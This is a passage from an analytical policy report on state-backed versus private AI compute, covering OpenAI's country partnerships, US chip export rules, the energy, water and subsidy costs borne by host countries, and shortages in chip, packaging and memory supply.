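If private companies are willing to pay for the chips, governments can concentrate on what only they can provide. Sacks said the American government wanted to make "permitting and power generation easier". Canada took a similar approach in September 2026, when it published voluntary principles under which builders should pay for the grid upgrades their projects need and bring lasting benefits to local communities, according to Mondaq's *Powering Up*. OpenAI and nearly two dozen other companies signed up. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, called Canada an "obvious place to look" for a data centre site, citing its stability and energy. The company had not made a decision, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI managing director says Canada an "obvious place" for data centre*.

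Faster permits have limits. The Loughton project got planning permission with a minister's help and still lost its main customer. Saari and Wu also warn that easier access to land, permits and energy may subsidise foreign hyperscalers, which are best placed to use it. They advise investing in energy and grids before hardware, because the wider economy can use a substation even if demand for AI falls. On this point the critics and the private developers want much the same thing from governments, though they disagree about who should get the power.

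### OpenAI's partnerships with governments

OpenAI offers governments an alternative to state-owned compute. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help them build data centres on their own territory, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up national start-up funds with local and OpenAI money (OpenAI, 2025). Eleven countries had joined by January 2026 (Business Standard, *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use*, 2026). The agreements differ so much that membership is a poor guide to whether a country gets compute. The first includes a 1 GW cluster (OpenAI, *Introducing Stargate UAE*), while the newest covers training and advice (Constantin, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, 2026). In India, OpenAI's main partner is a private company, the Tata Group (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI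 wants to make India central*, 2026).

| Country | Main content | New compute in the country? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | 1 GW cluster, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Norway | Data centre with OpenAI as first customer | Yes | Business Standard |
| India | OpenAI as first customer for 100 MW, possibly rising to 1 GW | Yes | Hindustan Times |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 GPUs, possibly rising to 31,000 | Paused | Constantin |
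| Estonia | ChatGPT for secondary schools | No | Business Standard |
| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | No | Constantin |
| Chile | Civil service training and start-up support, non-binding | No | Constantin |

The original offer asked partner countries to invest in Stargate's expansion as well as in their own facilities. The UAE agreed to put money into American sites alongside the Abu Dhabi cluster. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, including one to run its models on local infrastructure for the state oil company, while seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors. Chile's agreement does not commit either side to invest or buy anything.

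OpenAI also keeps control over its models. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it will review the risks before each deployment. It warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. One of the paper's principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A host could therefore provide the land and electricity for a data centre and still not get OpenAI's best model in it. Fortune (2025) reports that Kiril Evtimov, technology chief of OpenAI's Emirati partner G42, told a panel in May 2025 that countries would have to be inventive, for instance by using open-source models for some public services. He called the result "probably as sovereign as it will get".

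These terms may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants its schools and offices to use AI, and it can avoid buying chips altogether. If a government wants a data centre, OpenAI provides the anchor customer that Europe's gigafactories lack. But OpenAI then uses most of that capacity itself, and it can put the project on hold when conditions no longer suit it, as Britain found in April.

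## The case for letting the chip-supplying country decide who is served

Many buyers abroad need an American export licence for advanced chips, so OpenAI and a host government can agree on every detail of a data centre and still be unable to get the chips for it. Some American politicians want the US government to use that power to decide who gets chips and in what order. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants controls on AI chips to resemble those on sales of military equipment. Under the bill his committee approved in January 2026, Congress could block a licence with a joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

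The chip shortage strengthens this view because Nvidia can't fill all its orders and already chooses which customers wait. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks this keeps AI companies quiet about chip policy. "They can move you to the back of the line," he said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. An elected government arguably has a better claim than the seller to ration chips that matter for defence.

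Supporters disagree about how the government should use this power. Some want American customers to come first. Others want to sell to as many friendly countries as possible, so that they build on American technology before China can offer a substitute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to set a worldwide order of access to AI chips by sorting countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Britain and Canada faced few controls, second-tier countries could import only limited quantities without specific licences, and third-tier countries could import none, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*.

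Small orders needed no licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the allowance at more than 24 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American regulators use. One H100 scores about 15,800, so a buyer could get at least 1,500 of them without a licence. That would be enough for a university, but not for a national programme with frontier ambitions. The United States would therefore have partly decided how large such a programme could be in a second-tier country.

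Nvidia said the rule was based on "doomer science fiction". According to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, the Trump administration feared that it would hold back American innovation and leadership in AI. The Commerce Department called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", and in May 2025 announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal took effect only on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes.

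For the 18 months in between, the department had no replacement. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The new rule replaces the tiers with controls on particular countries and on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

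### American buyers first: the GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for chips while production for embargoed countries took up factory capacity. In November, three senators from each party introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

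Under the November text, a chipmaker that wanted to sell to a Chinese company would first have to publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. It would have to prefer any American buyer who took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. Without this certificate, the Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence.

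| Provision | September 2025 amendment | November 2025 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales that need a licence | All, except to countries on three lists of partners | Sales to companies in, or controlled from, embargoed countries such as China |
| Sales on which Americans get first refusal | Sales to embargoed countries and to countries that host, or plan to host, their military or intelligence sites | The same sales that need a licence |
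| What the seller must disclose | Price and quantity | A public notice, but no prices or customer names |
| Exemption for American companies | None | Approved companies can install chips they own and control in other countries without some existing licences |

Nvidia complained that the proposal would bring back restrictions like those of the Diffusion Rule. The complaint was fair for the September licence requirement, which covered much of the world, but not for the November one.

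The November bill, labelled "America First", would not have put Americans ahead of allies, so a British or Saudi government order would have kept its place in the queue. Nvidia now sells little to China. Its sales of less advanced chips to the region were $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, or about 2% of its recent quarterly revenue. Giving all of that capacity to American customers would hardly have shortened their wait. The bill would have mattered more if Washington had later allowed much larger sales to China.

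The main factual dispute was whether there was a shortage to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that any chip sold to China would have been one that another customer could not buy. Nvidia replied that the H20, the weaker chip it was then selling to China, had no effect on its other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was unconvinced, because the same factories make both. The November text seems closer to McGrail's view, since the backlog test also counts orders for similar chips that share a production process.

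That test has a gap, though, because an order counts as backlog only if the seller can't deliver it within "commercially standard" lead times. If every buyer waits a year, a year may become the standard, and those orders would then no longer count. The bill also bars officials from choosing among American buyers, so Nvidia could still serve a hyperscaler before the start-ups and universities that the September text named as intended beneficiaries.

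Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). White House adviser David Sacks urged senators to drop the bill because it conflicted with the plan to sell American chips widely, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He also preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) objected on free-trade grounds that existing controls already kept the most powerful chips out of China and that the bill would extend restrictions to weaker ones.

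The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but the House version did not include it and negotiators left it out in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia. A January 2026 rule on sales to China keeps a weaker form of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

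Banks has since turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast's committee approved by 42 votes to 2. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the new defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Eastland describes them as denying chips to China without giving Americans first refusal. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang, who had just returned as Nvidia's chief executive, said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to that effect.

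### Selling widely: the American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration mostly prefers to sell American chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wants them to be "already there and already around the world" when China can supply its own, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*. He seems to assume that countries rarely switch once they have trained staff and written software for one supplier's chips.

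In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which it has since renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Groups of companies offer packages with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Each group must name a target market and its foreign competitors there. The department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value is of US origin, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Foreign companies can join unless they have ties to China.

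The department received 78 applications and chose 33 in November 2026. Microsoft and IBM are among the 19 companies leading the chosen groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. They do not get a contract. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers.

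In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme's criteria partly address this concern, because they favour markets where American help could sway buyers choosing between American and Chinese technology. But single deals, which involve no full package, may look much like ordinary sales with diplomatic help.

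The programme also has a more basic limit, which is that faster licences let buyers receive chips but don't increase the supply. While Nvidia is sold out, wide export mostly changes which customers wait, and some of them may be American. The GAIN AI Act avoided this conflict by covering only adversaries.

The department gives similar reasons for its recent deals with individual countries. In November 2026 it announced that Qatar could buy up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, and said the deal would raise American exports to the Gulf and secure the United States' position as "the world's leading SI power". The announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), also mentions Qatari investment in the United States and an American trade surplus with Qatar. The year before, Washington had approved only up to 35,000 chips each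 for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026).

Two-thirds of Qatar's chip allowance is for data centres run by American companies, and one-third is for QAI, the state-owned AI company. The GAIN AI Act's exemption would likewise have helped American companies install their own chips abroad. Both approaches therefore put a foreign government that wants its own compute at a disadvantage, though it still gets a share under wide export.

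In March 2026 the administration also considered requiring buyers of 200,000 or more top-end chips, including those from allied countries, to invest in American data centres. This would have combined the two approaches, since foreign buyers would have got their chips and paid for more compute in the United States. The November rule was narrower.

### Whether buyers have an alternative

Both approaches assume that foreign buyers depend on American chips, but making buyers wait requires that dependence to last longer. If Washington delays sales, it has to hope that buyers won't find another supplier in the meantime. The case for selling quickly is that other suppliers may soon be available.

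For now, the evidence suggests that buyers of the most advanced chips still depend on American suppliers. In December 2025 Transport Topics described Nvidia's H200 as better than any Chinese-made chip, and the H200 is two generations behind the Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia now sells. That comparison is a year old, and China has had strong reasons to catch up. Chinese companies including Huawei have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. But Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment, so its growth is weak evidence of how many AI chips it exports. A slower chip may also be good enough for a ministry that wants to run a finished model rather than train one. Chinese chips are probably more competitive in that market than in frontier compute.

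Google and Amazon offer a more immediate alternative to Nvidia. Anthropic uses chips from both, and Transformer reports that some people suspect this is why it is willing to annoy Nvidia by supporting export controls. But these chips are also American, so switching to them doesn't reduce Washington's leverage over buyers.

Some chips designed by foreign companies also need American permission. Under the November 2026 rule, factories anywhere need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers can't and need individual approval. A country can therefore struggle as a supplier of chips even when it is a favoured buyer. Israel is one such buyer, and Nvidia's partners plan to install more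 than 200,000 GPUs there by 2030.

### The reply from allies

Allies can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because depending on one government that can decide who gets chips is risky, especially when its policy keeps changing. A state that began planning a large data centre under the Diffusion Rule's tiers might still be building it under the November 2026 rule. That rule added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, on the day it was published, and the Commerce Department can add more.

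American agencies do not always agree with one another. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department's own announcement, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split over whether to issue it. A foreign government that has won over the Commerce Department may find that other officials make the decision.

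The risk varies between allies. Britain and Canada were in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, and neither is among the five countries that now face new licence requirements. For them, the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models is a better reason to worry than the history of chip licences. Countries with looser ties to Washington have more reason to want their own supply, but they often have less money and expertise to build one.

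Support for domestic chip designers, such as Britain's plan to buy novel inference chips, would do more for the chip supply than another data centre full of Nvidia chips. British designers can probably qualify under the new rule, but the United States would still decide which countries' designers may qualify.

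## The case that host countries and other electricity users pay for both

An export licence determines who gets the chips, but the place that hosts the data centre must still supply the land, water and electricity. Residents' groups, environmental researchers and critics of the AI industry argue that local people bear much of this burden whether a company or a government owns the building. Some also argue that calling such projects "sovereign" helps persuade countries to host them.

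Data centres can use a large share of a city's or country's electricity. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that a planned 400 MW data centre near Durban could use electricity equal to as much as 25% of the city's current municipal demand, and that four others would need 34% of Cape Town's current supply. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), which summarises a UN University report. Mir Matin, who co-wrote the report, says people who live near data centres don't necessarily use the AI that runs there.

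### Discounts in India, guarantees in Kenya

Host governments often pay to attract these projects. Google committed about $15 billion over five years to a hub in Visakhapatnam, according to its *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*. The state of Andhra Pradesh approved incentives of up to Rs 22,002 crore (about $2.5 billion), including a 25% discount on land, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* also lists cheaper water for 10 years, one rupee off each unit of electricity for about 15 years, and a full refund of the state's sales tax during construction.

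The state capped the tax refund at about 2.5% of the Rs 87,520 crore investment in the data centre, but the cap on all the incentives together is about 25%. The electricity discount could be the largest item. A 1 GW campus at full power uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of one rupee per kilowatt-hour is worth about Rs 880 crore a year, or some Rs 13,000 crore over 15 years. The total will be lower if the campus opens in phases. Either taxpayers or other electricity customers will have to pay for the discount.

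Kenya did not agree to the terms for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati AI group G42 announced in May 2024. Two years later, President William Ruto said that running it would mean shutting off power for half the country, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

Ruto was describing the full 1 GW plan, which would equal about 40% of Kenya's record peak demand of 2,444 MW. The first phase was only 100 MW, or about 4%. Money was probably at least as big an obstacle as power. Thubron reports in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center* that the companies wanted Kenya to guarantee annual payments for part of the capacity, and that talks broke down when the government could not do so. Kenya would have supplied the site and power and also been the anchor customer. The companies have not formally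 cancelled the project.

### The comparison with sovereign oil

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the sale of "sovereign AI" with the way American and British companies ran Middle Eastern oil before the producing countries nationalised it. They read the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google and the model developers Meta, Cohere and Hugging Face. They matched the companies' promises to four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A company can offer one of these without the others, as when an American firm runs a "sovereign cloud" that keeps data inside the EU.

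Nvidia and Aramco have used similar language to sell their business. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership". It hired historians and political scientists to write appealing accounts of its work, and presented itself as helping the king to modernise the country. Nvidia describes its government deals as partnerships that will bring national leadership in AI. It also asks for territorial resources in return. For example, it lobbied the Japanese government to generate more electricity for AI.

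Oil concessions gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land. In Iran, the company that is now BP responded to disputes over labour and profits with complicated royalty formulas, which kept negotiations focused on the calculation rather than on who should control the oil. It also refined Iranian oil and sold it back to Iranians at very high prices. Oil companies trained local workers to operate their machinery but did most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalisation. New types of contract in the 1970s gave governments more formal authority, but many could not inspect the companies' operations closely enough to use it.

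The lesson about inspection and skills applies most directly to state-backed compute, because a ministry can own a data centre and still depend on the vendor to run it. Yew and colleagues cite NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models. Anyone can download it, but production use requires a licence starting at $4,500 per GPU per year, or about $4.6 million a year for 1,024 GPUs. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure the transferable skills a project leaves behind. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

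The comparison fails in an important respect, which Yew and colleagues partly acknowledge. Oil companies paid for access to something in the host's ground, while AI companies bring the product with them and sell it. A country that nationalised its oil field got the oil, but one that nationalised a data centre would get imported chips that lose value every year and would need the same suppliers to replace them. A builder can also find electricity and land in many countries, so most hosts have less bargaining power than the oil producers had. Hosts would do better to insist on owning the substations and power plants, which outlast the chips.

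The evidence that vendors get better terms by calling their products "sovereign" is weaker. Corporate blogs show how vendors describe their products, but not what effect the description had. Context's *As AI fuels growth of data centres, critics fight back* reports that local governments in Chile, the Netherlands and South Africa have offered data centres cheap land or tax breaks. The News Minute cites a state official who called Google's discounts in Andhra Pradesh standard benefits. Competition between hosts may be enough to explain such deals.

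Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) argue in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that the rhetoric of sovereignty helps justify costs to residents, who may end up supporting the vendor's own business as well as a national project. ICTworks, a blog on technology and development, goes further and says of sovereign AI that "the vendor wrote the policy", which overstates the case. Nvidia has a motive to shape policy, since sovereign AI brings it roughly $30 billion in revenue, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. But they also found that many of the projects meet a real need, for instance by giving local developers their first access to GPUs.

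### Water and emissions in four countries

In July 2026 Syed and colleagues estimated the environmental impact of sovereign compute in the UAE, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. They chose these countries to cover richer and poorer states with different degrees of environmental risk, and modelled the same hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100 chips in each. To estimate water use, they multiplied the computers' electricity use by a water-use rate for each cooling system, adjusted for climate. To estimate emissions, they multiplied the whole building's electricity use by the carbon intensity of the national grid. The table shows their results for evaporative cooling in a building with a power usage effectiveness of 1.8.

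| Country | Water per year (million litres) | CO₂ per year (tonnes) | Grid carbon intensity (grams of CO₂ per kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 | 468 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 | 696 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 | 670 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 | 95 |

On Sweden's grid the same work would emit 412 tonnes, about one thirty-fifth of the figure for Bangladesh. Keeping compute at home can therefore cause high carbon emissions, although the amount depends almost entirely on the grid.

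A single cluster in the UAE would use little water, about as much each day as 940 people need. A 1 GW campus, equal to about 425 such clusters, would use some 14.6 billion litres a year, enough for 400,000 people. Immersing the servers in fluid would cut that to about 240 million litres. Water use depends more on the cooling method than on who owns the campus.

Syed and colleagues call their results order-of-magnitude estimates because they used national or regional averages instead of measurements from real sites. The UAE figure uses the high end of their range for water, and the low end would give 20.6 million litres. The ranking by emissions is more reliable, since the grids differ by a factor of seven.

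Some of the study's background figures need more caution. It puts water use by India's data centres at roughly 150 billion litres in 2024. That would be more than a quarter of the world total, which the International Energy Agency estimates at 560 billion litres, according to Chatham House's *AI’s environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026). But India has 3.55 GW of data centre capacity, compared with 53.73 GW in the United States, according to National Herald's *Here's why hidden costs of AI boom fuel data centre backlash*. The Indian water figure is probably too high, or it counts something different. The study also lists the stalled Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya as under development.

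Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, protect the environment and keep resources affordable for citizens at the same time. Their four cases are too few to prove this, and their results suggest that a clean grid and better cooling remove much of the conflict. They also don't measure whether data centres take power from other users, but reason that each megawatt a data centre uses is unavailable to households. That is likely in Bangladesh, where power rationing is common. But many African homes without electricity have no line to connect them, so stopping a data centre would not give them power.

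### Conditions, sharing, smaller models or no new build

Many critics would accept new data centres under stricter conditions. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University team, says its report "is not a case against artificial intelligence". Ireland ended a four-year freeze on new grid connections only after it required data centres to generate power on site and get most of their electricity from new renewable projects, according to Financial Express' *People against AI*. Australia's prime minister has announced plans for a law requiring large data centres to supply or underwrite new generation and minimise their water use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center battles marking politics worldwide*.

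Chatham House is concerned that developing countries, which feel pressure to sign quickly, may commit to long contracts before they have rules on who gets water and at what price. Bangladesh's draft AI policy calls for central GPU procurement across government but doesn't mention water or where the data centres should go. Syed and colleagues want governments to assess flood, drought and heat risks at each site, and publicly funded facilities to report their water use.

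They also recommend that countries with little demand share regional facilities, as the African Union proposes. Africa has about 15,000 GPUs, fewer than half as many as the IndiaAI Mission, so 55 separate national programmes would leave most countries with very small clusters. Sharing would also let Africa run more of its compute on clean grids like Kenya's. But a country that uses a neighbour's data centre has to trust that neighbour to keep providing access in a crisis, which weakens the security-of-supply argument.

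Smaller models offer the largest savings on paper. Syed and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 68,850 megawatt-hours (MWh), about 18 times the 3,760 MWh needed to train a national model from scratch on 4,096 GPUs. Their estimate for adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for a week is about 40,000 times lower than the frontier figure, but that comparison is misleading because it leaves out the energy used to train the existing model. The UN University report attributes 80% to 90% of AI's energy use to running finished models rather than training them, so a small model saves most if people use it every day in place of a large one.

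Some opponents want to halt all new construction, at least temporarily. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres. The pause lasts up to a year and covers projects above 50 MW, so small public or university clusters could still go ahead.

### The reply on tax, power and skills

Technology companies say hosts gain investment, tax revenue and jobs. The gain in tax revenue is hard to assess where the same government refunds or waives part of the tax. Andhra Pradesh refunds its sales tax during construction, and Brazil exempts spending on computing equipment from key federal taxes. A fair test would compare the tax a data centre pays over its life, after concessions, with what another user of the same land and power would have paid.

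The evidence on jobs favours the critics. The Brookings Institution found that data centres create fewer local jobs than the industry often claims, although large sites run by technology companies do better than sites where operators rent space to remote customers. Amazon forecasts that its €7.8 billion investment in its European sovereign cloud will support an average of 2,800 full-time jobs a year in German businesses, which is about €2.8 million of investment per job.

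Builders have a stronger reply on electricity, because they can pay for generation that a poor country could not finance alone. Google has promised new transmission lines, clean generation and storage in Andhra Pradesh, according to The Federal. Whether this protects other users depends on when the power is available. A solar farm can generate as much electricity as a data centre uses in a year and still leave the grid to supply it at night, so storage matters as much as the panels. Ruto also concluded from the stalled Kenyan project that more generation was needed, and he wants to raise the country's capacity from about 3,000 MW to 10,000 MW by 2030. He also used the project to justify a contested plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

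Gulf states have an easier case to make. In Arab News' *AI infrastructure under scrutiny*, Lina Tayara, an industry consultant, argues that the region has energy and land to spare and can turn cheap power into water through desalination. Syed and colleagues object that this creates a loop, since cooling requires more desalination, which uses more energy. The loop exists but is small. Modern membrane plants need about 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre, so desalinating all the water for the modelled UAE cluster would take some 120 MWh a year, compared with about 20,600 MWh for the cluster itself. Older thermal plants need several times as much energy, but even they would add only a few per cent to the cluster's energy use.

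Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. That number does not show whether they can work without Nvidia's tools, and this kind of dependence was the weakness of the oil companies' training. A government could test for it by checking whether local staff can move a working system to another supplier's chips.

### Factual questions that divide the four positions

Much of the dispute over state-backed and private compute depends on six questions that evidence can at least partly answer. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much a country should pay for independence or how much disruption residents should accept.

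| Subject | Disputed question | What depends on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Does one buyer's order make another buyer wait? | If it does, every state order or export sale has a cost for someone else. If not, there is little reason to ration chips. |
| Power | Do data centres add as much electricity supply as they use, when they use it? | If not, households and other businesses bear a cost, whoever owns the data centre. |
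| Sites | Do state-backed and private builders want the same places? | If they do, governments have to choose between them. |
| Scale | Can a state programme build, staff and fill a very large data centre before its chips are out of date? | If not, public money is better spent on smaller or shared facilities. |
| Finance | Does state money add capacity, or replace private money? | This determines whether state investors are rivals of the AI companies or their backers. |
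| Control | Can a host or owner keep the compute running if a foreign supplier or operator objects? | If not, ownership gives little of the security that governments pay for. |

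## Does one buyer's chip order delay another's?

In late 2026, one buyer's chip order usually delays another's, because chipmakers have sold most of their capacity well in advance and can't add much more within a year. How long the delay lasts and who bears it depend on which part of the supply chain runs short and how suppliers divide what they have. Those who wait seem to be mostly small or late buyers, including some public bodies, rather than the largest AI companies.

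### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a contract chipmaker, or foundry, prints many copies of a circuit. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and in 2026 most of the new ones moved to the same production process, N3. These include Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). A government that switches from Nvidia to another designer therefore often waits for the same factories.

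The research firm SemiAnalysis, which The Decoder cites, estimates that AI chips took just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. It expected the process to run above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is adding factories, but its second plant in Arizona is not expected to begin volume production until the third quarter of 2027, and another N3-class plant in Tainan not until the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's October investor conference.

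Until then, extra wafers will come mainly from the smartphone industry, which also uses N3 but now needs less of it because expensive memory has weakened phone sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, which is also the minimum number of chips that the EU's seven planned gigafactories would need.

The next stage is advanced packaging. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), puts the processor and its memory in one package so that data can move between them quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a capacity of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 and 200,000. These figures imply growth of about 50% to 115% in 2027. The equipment now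 takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Testing has also slowed, and a Rubin chip could need up to seven times as long on the test machines as a Hopper chip did.

The package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. SK hynix, a South Korean company with almost half of the world market, says demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company's HBM and DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, are "effectively sold out" through 2029, a claim that includes volumes still under negotiation. SK hynix (2026) says signed long-term contracts cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

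Memory is probably the tightest stage, though a figure from TSMC, taken literally, would make wafers scarcer. *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* (Maruccia) reports that the company's chief executive told investors around the start of 2026 that its most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. But customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so these ratios of supply to demand are unreliable.

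Prices are better evidence. TSMC is reportedly considering increases of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers and up to 20% for CoWoS. Memory prices have risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to JPMorgan research cited in TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. Memory makers can convert lines from DRAM to HBM, but HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity, and AI servers need DRAM too. In this way, the AI boom also raises costs for buyers who don't want AI chips, such as a university replacing ordinary servers.

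The average shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest, at least for Nvidia's customers. In August, customers had forecast a doubling. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for its next fiscal year from 70% to 75%, according to Tom's Hardware. If demand has not changed since August, about an eighth of it will go unmet. Nvidia gave no new demand figure in December, but said that demand was still well above supply, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. Customers could bear a shortage of an eighth if it were spread evenly, but some face larger shortages than others.

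### How suppliers divide scarce output

Suppliers ration chips at several points. TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among chip designers, the designers divide finished chips among cloud companies and server makers, and those firms choose among users. A public body normally enters near the end, after others have made most of these decisions.

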